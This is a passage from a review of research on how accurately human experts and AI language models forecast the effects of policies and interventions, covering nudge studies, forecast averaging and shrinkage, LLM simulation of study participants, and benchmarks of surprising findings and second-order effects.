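People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, although most earlier research had found the opposite. DellaVigna and Vivalt could follow the same people from study to study, and they traced the result to a group of overconfident forecasters. But when they compared each person's forecasts only with that person's other forecasts, the more confident ones were slightly more accurate. So when two experts disagree, the more confident one is not the safer choice, but asking a single expert which of their own predictions they trust most can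 help.

### Experts against "no effect"

A forecast can contain useful information and still be less accurate than a crude guess. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) reanalysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Three of the studies concerned nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder, that encourage a choice without forcing it. Bowen compared the experts' predictions with a prediction of zero effect for every nudge.

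In the first study, 90 practitioners predicted how well 53 nudges would get a gym chain's customers to exercise. In the second, 24 professors and graduate students predicted how 22 kinds of text message would affect flu vaccination among Walmart customers. In the third, 237 experts each predicted the results of 14 trials, drawn at random from 126 that two large American "nudge units" had run.

Bowen scored the forecasts by squaring the gap between forecast and result, so a miss of 4 points counts four times as much as a miss of 2. Lower scores are better.

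| What experts predicted | Average prediction | Average result | Experts' squared error | Squared error of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Extra vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Increase in the desired behaviour, in percentage points | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

The rule predicted outcomes clearly better in all three studies. The practitioners overestimated the effects of all 53 gym nudges. Experience helped little. In the third study, even experts who had run more than five trials overestimated the effect by 2.2 percentage points on average.

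The other two studies gave similar results. Economists predicted how hard people would work at a key-pressing task under 15 different incentives, after seeing the results for no pay, low pay and higher pay. A straight line drawn between those three results, as though people cared only about money, predicted effort at least as well as the economists did. Psychologists estimated the chance that published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Their average estimate was 54%, but only about 32% of the findings held up, and the psychologists would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

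Bowen suggests several reasons for this optimism. Journals prefer to publish large effects, so experts read about more successes than failures. Experts may also want to believe that their field works. And a question about a nudge makes them focus on the nudge rather than on the jobs, moods and weather that have the most influence on whether someone goes to the gym. Evidence of failure may not be enough to correct the error. In *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, forecasters who were told that a pilot study had found no effect were still too optimistic about the full trial.

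This comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts because nudges are weak interventions, so zero is a good guess. It might be a much worse guess for a large cash transfer or a ban. Predicting zero for everything also can't help anyone choose between programs. Experts can help with that choice, though individually only a little. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large randomised experiments. Only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would have the larger effect, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

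### Forecasts of social change

To predict how many people will be out of work after a jobs program, an official has to forecast both the program's effect and what unemployment would be without it. Social scientists have not been much better at forecasting social trends like this.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in forecasting American social trends during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the first, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They chose which measures to forecast and predicted each month's value from May 2020 to April 2021. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three mechanical methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a "random walk", which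 starts from recent values and adds random steps like those in the past.

The scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. The organisers also gave the data to 802 members of the public. The scientists were more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight. The second tournament began six months later, with 120 teams and data from the first months of the pandemic. This time the scientists beat all three methods on five measures, but they did worse than a straight line at predicting polarisation.

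The pandemic made this an unusually hard test. In the first tournament, the teams' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. Many teams had stayed close to the latest figures from before the pandemic took hold and predicted too little change. Merton described this error of expecting the past to continue. Experts in the nudge studies made the opposite error, expecting too much change from a small intervention.

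Teams that used the historical data were more accurate, and simple statistical models did better than complex ones. Teams that relied on theory or intuition alone were no more accurate than the public. Teams with a member who had published on the topic were also more accurate, which seems to conflict with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding about expertise. But this advantage explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, so any conflict is small. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Experience in forecasting tournaments helped, but according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, around 80% of participants had never made such forecasts. Practised forecasters might therefore be more accurate than these teams were.

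### Averaging and shrinking forecasts

Averaging several experts' forecasts makes them more accurate, because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) averaged forecasts from 208 academics about the key-pressing experiment. Across the 15 incentives, the average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was also more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters.

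Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. The average squared error of a set of forecasts has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average, and it is the only part of the squared error that averaging the forecasts reduces. In Bowen's gym study, the experts were too high by 2.32 visits a week on average. This shared error squares to 5.4, about 90% of their total squared error of 6.02, so averaging could have helped very little. In the vaccination study, the shared error was 2.41, which squares to 5.8, only 9% of the total, so averaging could have helped a great deal. But 5.8 is still higher than the 4.80 that "no effect" scored, and the same is true of the other two nudge studies. On these figures, even averaging that removed all the variance would have left the experts less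 accurate than the "no effect" rule, though the margin of error in the vaccination study is wide.

The other correction deals with the shared error. Shrinking a forecast means multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, which moves it towards zero:

shrunk forecast = *k* × average forecast

The best value of *k* is calculated from earlier forecasts whose results are now known. The value that minimises the squared error is the sum of the products of each forecast and its result, divided by the sum of the squared forecasts. Suppose experts predicted effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 SD in three earlier trials, and the results were 0.02, 0.12 and 0.14 SD. Then *k* is 0.068 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.5.

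Suppose five experts predict the effect of a new tutoring scheme on reading scores. Their forecasts are −0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 SD, and the scheme raises scores by 0.08 SD. The experts miss by 0.19 SD on average. Their average forecast is 0.20 SD, which misses by 0.12 SD, while a guess of zero misses by 0.08 SD. Halving the average forecast gives 0.10 SD, which misses by 0.02 SD and matches the closest expert.

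Zero is a sensible point to shrink towards because many interventions have little measurable effect. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) followed up 5,057 hypotheses that economists had registered in advance. Eight to nine years later, 42% had public results, and 64% of those results were null, meaning that the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero.

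Halving predictions is only a rule of thumb. In Bowen's vaccination study, it would have turned the average prediction of 4.5 into 2.25, close to the result of 2.1. In the nudge-unit trials, halving would have given 2.49 against a result of 1.61, which is also closer than a prediction of zero. But the gym practitioners' prediction would still have been more than seven times too high. Shrinking predictions can also hide real differences between programs. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Example Uses* describes a study by Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea in which experts overestimated improvements in general but underestimated how much they varied between tasks. Halving those forecasts would lower the overall level but make the predicted differences even smaller.

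DellaVigna and Vivalt's revised paper combines the two corrections and gives more weight to forecasters with a better record. An AI adviser should have to beat this kind of combined forecast, because beating one unaided expert is fairly easy.

Where earlier trials of the same intervention exist, their average result is another benchmark for judging forecasts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested this benchmark on 47 pairs of a development program and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each study's result from the others gave a median error of 0.093 SD. AI models had smaller errors, but on a different set of studies.

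### Harms that nobody asked about

In all these studies, experts predicted the size of an effect that researchers had already decided to measure. Suppose researchers had asked experts how many fewer pedestrians would be hit because of Toronto's countdown displays. The experts might have answered accurately without thinking of the drivers who could also see the countdown. Accurate answers to such questions are weak evidence that a forecaster would notice a harm the researchers hadn't asked about.

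The methods that improve accuracy can also make harm harder to notice. Shrinking a positive forecast towards zero, for example, can't turn it into a prediction of harm. In Welsh and Rocque's count of crime-prevention studies, a forecaster who never predicted a harmful result would have been right in about 96% of cases but would have missed every harmful program.

Averaging can also hide a warning. In the tutoring example, one of the five experts expected reading scores to fall. That expert was wrong, but might have had a good reason, such as knowing that the sessions would replace better lessons. Someone who sees only the average of 0.20 SD can't tell that anyone expected a fall, and a survey that collects only numbers would not record the expert's reason.

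People sometimes foresee such harms, as Holzer, Raphael and Stoll did years before New Jersey and New York City passed ban-the-box laws. But we can't tell from well-known cases like this how often experts miss a harm, or how many equally plausible warnings turned out to be wrong.

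## How well AI models predict measured effects

Language models can make the same kinds of forecasts that researchers have collected from experts. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events and statistics, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* mainly to the fact that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

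A model that forecasts events well may still be unable to predict what an intervention will change. To test whether it can, researchers need trials whose results were not in the model's training data.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, further on results from 74 published articles on experiments that tried to change what people eat or throw away. The model predicted the right direction for 79% of the results held back for testing. On 12 experiments that were still unpublished, it was right only 55% of the time, and always answering "negative" would have been right 50% of the time.

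Twelve experiments are too few to measure accuracy well. The published results may also have been easier to predict, because some of them were in GPT-3.5's original training data. Two of the unpublished experiments paid people, which was rare in the researchers' training examples, and the model's estimates of effect size were far worse with those two included.

### Forecasts from study plans

The strongest test so far is Vivalt's November 2026 study. Vivalt gave six models plans that researchers had registered before their trials, mostly on a registry run by the American Economic Association, and asked the models to predict the effects. The models could not search the web. Vivalt then compared the predictions with results that first became public in 2026, after each model's knowledge cutoff.

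A search found 100 candidate studies, and 39 papers met the requirements on publication date and detail. Their subjects included tutoring software in India, savings and health in Kenya, and help for job seekers. Claude Opus 5 drafted forecasting questions from the studies' plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model had access to the finished papers. One question was how much a set of pricing offers would change the chance that a visitor to a shop bought something.

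Most of the draft questions then dropped out.

| What remained at each step | Questions |
|---|---|
| Draft questions from the plans of 39 papers | 14,103 |
| Questions that matched a number in the finished paper | 5,307 |
| Matches that Vivalt could convert to standard deviations | 3,171 |
| Matches that measured a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| Matches close enough to count as the same question | 1,519 |
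| Main sample, without questions about how an effect changes along a scale such as income | 1,459 |

The main sample covers 36 papers and about a tenth of the draft questions. The first step removed the most questions, because the papers often had no single number that answered them. Researchers choose which of their planned results to report, so the sample cannot show how well models would have predicted the unreported ones.

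GPT-6 Astra has a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on papers released from May onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (SD), or about 0.8 points on a reading test with an SD of 15 points. Vivalt's main benchmark, which used the average effect in the other papers as its prediction for each paper, had a median error of 0.082 SD. The mean errors were larger, at 0.098 SD for the model and 0.122 SD for the benchmark, because some predictions were far off.

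Squared errors put all six models ahead of both simple rules on these 21 papers.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| "No effect" every time | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting "no effect", a rule that had beaten the human experts in Bowen's three nudge studies. The model's forecasts also needed less shrinking than human ones. Among the three newest models, a 0.10 SD higher forecast corresponded to a result about 0.09 SD higher, whereas Vivalt advises cutting human predictions by about half.

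Some of the remaining error comes from the trials. A trial's reported effect differs from the true effect by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. On average, therefore:

squared error against the reported effect = squared error against the true effect + (standard error)²

For 538 of the 862 questions, Vivalt could subtract the part of the error that came from chance variation in the trials. This lowered GPT-6 Astra's squared error on those questions from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so about two-fifths of the apparent error was noise that no forecaster could have predicted.

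Three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions, and questions from the same paper are not independent tests, so the effective sample is smaller than the question count. Vivalt therefore gave every paper equal weight. The three papers' plans also contained results from pilot studies, which might have helped the models, but leaving these papers out hardly changed the comparison. Removing any other single paper also made little difference, with GPT-6 Astra's squared error staying between 0.018 and 0.022.

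Leakage probably doesn't explain the models' success. Vivalt excluded papers if any of their results had appeared earlier, for example in a seminar abstract. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers, though they did for some of the excluded ones. When Vivalt dropped about half of the papers, starting with those the models had predicted best, the models still predicted more accurately than the average of the other papers.

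The comparison with earlier trials of the same intervention is less conclusive. Those trials had larger effects, which makes large errors more likely, so Vivalt rescaled their effects to match those in the new trials. After that, averaging the earlier trials gave a squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. Chance could produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Vivalt had no human forecasts of the new trials, so the study does not show whether a model beats the averaged and shrunk forecasts of an expert panel.

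Vivalt asked the models for a single number and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain 80% of results. Five of the models' ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3%.

Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a user can get some idea of which ones to trust less. Rewording the request made little difference. Vivalt asked the models to consider similar past studies and, separately, to weigh several scenarios, but neither instruction improved accuracy across the models.

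### Simulating the people in a study

Researchers can also use a model to simulate the participants in an experiment. They give it a short description of a person, such as a college-educated 39-year-old American man, followed by the text that one group in the experiment read and the question that group answered. They treat the model's output as that person's answer. After repeating this for many simulated people in each group, they compare the groups' averages, as they would in a real experiment.

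A direct forecast, like those in Vivalt's study, estimates the difference without simulating individual answers. It can also take into account things a simulated participant would not know, such as how many people usually drop out of such a program. Simulation suits experiments in which people read something and then answer a question, because the model can process the same text.

The largest test of simulation appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, and her colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 469 effects among 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memory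 of the results can't explain it.

In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. It was therefore better at ranking messages than at estimating the size of their effects. Human experts make a similar error, and shrinking the predictions could correct much of it. Bickley also reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which would happen if people and the model tended to make different mistakes.

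GPT-4's predictions correlated less well with the measured effects in a second set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same outcome, as in the trial of 53 nudges for gym customers. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that the interventions in a megastudy often have similar effects, which leaves little difference for any forecaster to detect.

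Because simulations exaggerate effects, some researchers propose using them only to pick the most promising intervention. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are less precise than they appear. A simulation can rank ten messages from best to worst even if the top five would work equally well on real people. The precision varies by topic, and researchers can measure it only by comparing the ranking with human results.

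Simulations are also less reliable when an effect depends on circumstances. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Some harms are interaction effects, because a program can help most participants and hurt a few. In Poulin, Dishion and Burraston's trial of group sessions for high-risk teenagers, those who started with little delinquency were especially affected.

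According to the same paper, simulations often produce statistically significant effects where the original experiments found none. A planner who used simulations to look for side effects could therefore get many false alarms.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o discuss foreign-policy decisions in groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The simulated effects were in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons, but their size was less reliable. The model may have had an advantage because the human results were published in 2022 and the experiments tested well-known biases, such as taking more risks to avoid a loss.

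### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A simulation can give answers that closely resemble those of real people and still mispredict a treatment effect, because the effect is a difference between two averages. Many researchers judge simulations by this resemblance. Suppose that 40% of people get vaccinated without a reminder and 44% with one. A simulation that puts both rates at 42% is within 2 percentage points of each, but it predicts no effect. One that puts them at 60% and 64% predicts the effect exactly, even though both rates are 20 points too high.

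*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests how closely the two kinds of accuracy are related. It uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant. The paper compares the simulations with two simple regressions (formulas fitted to people's real answers).

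The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, with an average error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, while the regressions were off by just over 4. In countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, the predicted effects were only slightly more accurate (rank correlation 0.10).

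Trying to make the simulated answers more realistic sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. When the researchers gave the models real answers from six similar people, the simulated answers moved closer to the human ones, but the error in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which took the models through each person's values and beliefs first, reduced the error in eight of the nine comparisons, even though its answers were less realistic than those from the first prompt.

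The models were least accurate at predicting behavior, which the experiment measured by how many trees participants earned through a tedious task. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with effort on that task among the real participants (0.11), but more strongly in GPT-4o-mini's simulation (0.39). The model seems to have based its predictions of how people would act partly on the beliefs it predicted for them. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of a message, the simulated beliefs shifted accordingly, but the simulated actions did not change in a consistent direction.

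This weakness matters because many unintended consequences come from behaviour that people were not asked to adopt. Drivers in Toronto could speed up when they saw the countdown without changing their opinions. Larger models might do better than the three in this study, and climate messages are only one kind of intervention.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when predicting real behaviour, which had been checked against official records. The researchers simulated the participants of two trials, in Ghana and Sweden, that had tried to increase Covid-19 vaccination through interventions such as health messages, reminders and cash payments. They used GPT-4o and four smaller models, which they could train further because those models' weights are public.

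They trained the smaller models on records from 14 related experiments and surveys, on a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial's own participants or villages, or on both. They kept 60% of each trial out of the training to check the predictions. The table gives the effects of the payments on vaccination, in percentage points.

| Source of the estimate | Payment in Sweden | Low payment in Ghana | High payment in Ghana |
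|---|---|---|---|
| Result in the part of the trial kept for checking | 4.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Pilot sample, without any model | 2.6 | 22.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| Four models trained on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | −14.8 to 11.3 |
| Four models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | −5.4 to 3.4 |

Training on related studies didn't help much. The four models' predictions for the Swedish payment differed by 50 points, and one model predicted that the payment would backfire. GPT-4o's prediction for Sweden was close to the measured effect, but the trial's results were already public when OpenAI trained the model. For Ghana, GPT-4o predicted that both payments would lower vaccination. An official who trusted that forecast might have dropped the low payment, which raised vaccination by 13.3 points.

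After training on the pilot, the models mainly copied it, including results that were due to chance. This made the simulations look much better, and most of the vaccination rates they produced were within the range that chance alone would explain. In Ghana, whole villages tended to accept or refuse vaccination together, and the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each intervention. The models learned which of those villages had high rates, but this was of little use for predicting the effect of a payment elsewhere.

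In Sweden, the typical error of the models trained on pilot data was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of no effect. In Ghana, their typical error was 6.1 to 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for a forecast of no effect. Batistoni and colleagues also fitted ordinary regressions to the same training data. In 72 comparisons, a language model was more accurate than the regression once and less accurate 26 times, and the rest showed no clear difference.

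The trials were too small to determine how accurate the forecasts were. Chance alone could have produced typical errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so even exact forecasts of the true effects might not have beaten the forecast of no effect. The study gives no evidence that the pilot-trained models had learned the effects, but it could not have detected a modest ability to predict them.

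These results are compatible with Vivalt's. Batistoni and colleagues tested simulation with older or smaller models on two trials, while Vivalt tested direct forecasts by much stronger models on dozens of papers. Averaging over many papers removes some of the noise, so a modest advantage becomes visible. Neither study compared the two methods on the same trials, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the models. However, an official usually has one decision to make, and a good average record does not guarantee an accurate forecast for that decision.

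### From measured effects to unintended consequences

Vivalt's results apply most directly when somebody has already thought of a possible side effect and wants to know how large it might be. The study's questions covered the main aims of each trial as well as secondary outcomes and effects on particular groups, some of which concerned harms the researchers had already considered. For example, one trial examined whether AI assistance with drafting patents improves people's expertise or erodes it.

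Ashokkumar and her colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that would make people less willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Bickley discusses the risk that someone could use a model to choose the most damaging post from a set. An official could use the same ability to check whether a planned message might put people off.

In all of these tests, as in the surveys of human experts, the researchers specified which outcome to predict. A model that accurately estimates the change in heroin deaths when asked might still leave heroin out of a list of possible side effects.

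Vivalt's data, in which a positive number always means a good outcome, also contained relatively few negative results and few negative forecasts. The reported errors are averages over all the results, so they can be small even if a model predicts none of the harmful ones. Suppose that 96 of 100 programs raise test scores by 0.05 SD and four lower them by 0.10 SD. A model that predicts a gain of 0.05 SD for every program has a median error of zero and a mean error of only 0.006 SD, but it misses all four harmful programs.

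Small harms would be hard to detect even for a model asked to look for them. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, nearly as large as the average effect of 0.06 SD in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's review of education trials. If the model predicts a gain of 0.03 SD, a small loss would not be surprising.

The ranges are more useful for this purpose than the single forecasts. Suppose a model predicts that a tutoring scheme will raise reading scores by 0.10 SD, with an 80% range from −0.05 to 0.25. If the possible results follow a bell curve, the trial has about a 20% chance of reporting a loss, so an official would learn that harm is possible even though the forecast is positive. But the ranges describe what a trial would report, so part of that 20% is the chance that a harmless scheme will look harmful in a noisy trial. Ranges that contain the right share of all results may also be wrong about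 the rare bad ones.

Many proposals are also less detailed than the plans in Vivalt's study, which usually specified who would take part, what the researchers would measure and when. Models tended to forecast better from longer plans, though the studies with long plans may have been easier to predict for other reasons. An official who has only a short outline of a new program will probably get forecasts with larger errors.

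Effects that reach everyone are the hardest to learn about from trials. If an intervention also changes prices, wages or competition for the comparison group, a randomized trial will miss or mismeasure that change. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with, 37 used random assignment.

Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 200 job seekers, half of whom would find work without a training scheme. The town trains 100 of them, and 60 of the trained people get jobs, which leaves 40 jobs for the other 100. Comparing the two groups in a trial gives an estimated employment effect of 20 percentage points, although the number of people in work has not changed. A model that predicted 20 points would get a perfect score, but an official who relied on it would wrongly expect the scheme to increase total employment.

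Economists call such market-wide adjustments general equilibrium effects. *Generalization in the Tropics* (Peters, Langbein and Roberts, 2018) reviewed randomised trials in development policy and found that most published ones did not discuss these effects or other reasons the results might not hold elsewhere. Training on such papers gives a model little information about what happens when a small program becomes a national one.

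Laws and national rules often take effect for everyone at once, as the OxyContin reformulation did, so researchers can't study them with random assignment. Only two of the 39 papers lacked random assignment, one on school phone bans and the other on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Two papers are too few to show whether models can forecast the effects of such rules as well as they forecast trial results.

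## Tests on surprising results and second-order effects

A few tests come closer than forecasts of trial results to showing whether models can foresee backfires and side effects. Their questions cover findings that contradict common expectations, people's reactions to new rules, or a policy's risks.

### Forty published findings

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) asked GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 40 published findings. Thirteen findings, such as the benefits of small classes in Tennessee, matched what an informed layperson would expect, 21 contradicted that expectation, and six could plausibly have gone either way. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, which gave 8,000 answers.

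For 26 of the findings, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The two hardest findings both involved a rule that seems to have done the opposite of what its supporters expected.

In 1998, day-care centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published the finding in 2000 as "A Fine Is a Price". The explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but now saw the fine as payment for the extra time. Although this is one of the most widely cited experiments in behavioural economics, the models were right about its result only 39% of the time.

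Right-to-carry laws let people in many American states carry concealed handguns in public. John Donohue and colleagues estimated in 2019 that these laws increased violent crime. According to deterrence theory, the laws should reduce it, because an attacker can't tell who is armed. The models' answers matched the 2019 estimate 38% of the time.

Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. The table covers only the questions with three possible answers. He reports the figures for the eight surprising findings, and the figures for the other 18 can be calculated from the overall averages.

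| Prompt | Surprising findings (8) | Other findings (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| List mechanisms and confounders, then predict | 85% | 98% |
| Some analysts think the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings, but by only 13.8 points on surprising ones. He suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it. When the prompt contained an invented "analyst consensus" that the policy had made no difference (the last prompt in the table), accuracy on the surprising findings fell from 70% to 41.6%.

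Asking the models the same question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on the surprising findings only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. A user who gets the same forecast ten times therefore has little extra reason to believe it.

### Were the surprising findings harder?

He concludes that models fail when evidence contradicts intuition. But averaged over all five prompts, they were right on 69% of the three-way questions about surprising findings and 68.2% of those about obvious ones. These averages combine opposite results from different prompts. With the step-by-step and structured prompts, which a careful user would most likely choose, the models did about 13 points worse on the surprising findings than on the rest. With the econometrician and false-consensus prompts, they did better on the surprising ones.

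A gap of 13 points is small when there are only eight findings. If all four models consistently got one finding wrong, the average would fall by 12.5 points.

A model that gives a different answer on the gun-law finding may not be wrong. He acknowledges that researchers still debate the effect of right-to-carry laws, so the model may be drawing on the other side of that debate. The finding is surprising only to people who expect armed citizens to deter crime, since anyone who thinks that more guns lead to more violence would have predicted it. The answer key also treats the effect of ban the box on employment as settled, although studies of it conflict.

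The wording of the questions may explain other errors. The three-way prompts were about what would have happened without the policy, so the right answer was the reverse of the published finding. For the day-care fines, the right answer was that lateness would have decreased. A model that had learned the published finding could still answer wrongly by failing to reverse it. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease", which fits this mistake as well as it fits He's explanation. The same mistake would also explain why the models missed about a quarter of the unsurprising findings with a plain prompt, but only about 3% when prompted to reason step by step.

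Not every model had the problem. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 94.5% of the three-way questions about surprising findings and 94.3% of all the three-way questions, even with the misleading prompt included. GPT-4.1 scored 43.2% on the surprising ones. The tests date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

It is also unclear who would find these results surprising. He sorted them alone, then asked three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine to predict them. Each predicted 25 or 26 of the 40 correctly. Their agreement with one another was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

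The overall accuracy of 79.6% is even less informative because it includes 14 yes/no questions for which the right answer was always "no". Thirteen of the 21 surprising findings are in this group, and they mostly concern effects that people expected but researchers did not find, such as job losses after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. That leaves only a handful of questions about programs that did harm.

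A high score on those questions would still not demonstrate foresight, because He chose findings prominent enough to be in the models' training data. Accuracy was unrelated to how many citations a study had, which He takes as a sign that the models were not simply recalling famous results, but this is weak evidence because all 40 findings are well known.

### Results that do not carry over

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test, using findings that nobody had picked for being famous or surprising. It extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals and tested 19 models on samples of them. Each question described the setting, the intervention and the outcome measured. The models had to say whether the study had found a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect.

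On 947 economics questions, GPT-5.2 was right 72.9% of the time, well below its score on He's three-way questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 83.9%. GPT-5.2 probably scored lower here partly because "no effect" was sometimes the right answer, which it never was in He's three-way questions. Like the experts in Bowen's nudge studies, the models tended to predict that interventions would have an effect. Averaged over all the tasks, the 19 models correctly predicted only 19% of the null results, compared with 78% of the positive effects and 64% of the negative ones.

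Lee and colleagues also tested whether the models made the error Merton singled out, which is to expect an earlier result to repeat itself. They gave the models the result of one study and asked them to predict the result of a related study in a different setting. In one example, they told the models how a higher subsidy had affected the take-up of insurance in an experiment in Jiangxi, China, and asked them to predict its effect in an American insurance exchange.

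In 291 of the 415 pairs, the two studies had the same result, and showing the models the earlier one raised their average accuracy from 83% to 88%. In the other 124 pairs, the results differed, and showing the earlier one lowered accuracy from 56% to 44%. Showing them an unrelated study lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both groups, so distraction explains only part of the fall, and the models were also relying on a finding that was true somewhere else.

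An official who describes a successful pilot from another city in the prompt will probably get a better forecast if the two cities respond alike, and a worse one if they don't. The official usually won't know whether they will.

Accuracy on the pairs with different results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time and GPT-5.2 48%. In a smaller test, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low improved its accuracy on these pairs, but raising it further brought no consistent gain. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the scores, because accuracy on papers published after the models' knowledge cutoffs was only about 5 percentage points lower for the commercial models and 1 point higher for the open ones.

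### Rule changes on Weibo

Social media platforms keep daily records that can reveal second-order effects. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrective notes to misleading posts. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to forecast what would happen to this system after five policy changes between November 2023 and October 2025. One change allowed more people to write notes, and another introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes.

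The forecasts covered the number of notes submitted, the number of people writing them, the number of notes displayed, and engagement (the likes, comments and reposts a typical note received). The models predicted whether each would rise, fall or stay within 20% of its expected level, first over two weeks and then over days 29 to 90. The expected level was a statistical projection from activity before the change. This gave 40 questions, which 12 people familiar with the system also answered using the same materials.

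| Forecaster | First two weeks | Days 29 to 90 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Average of the 12 people | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Always "increase" | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% |

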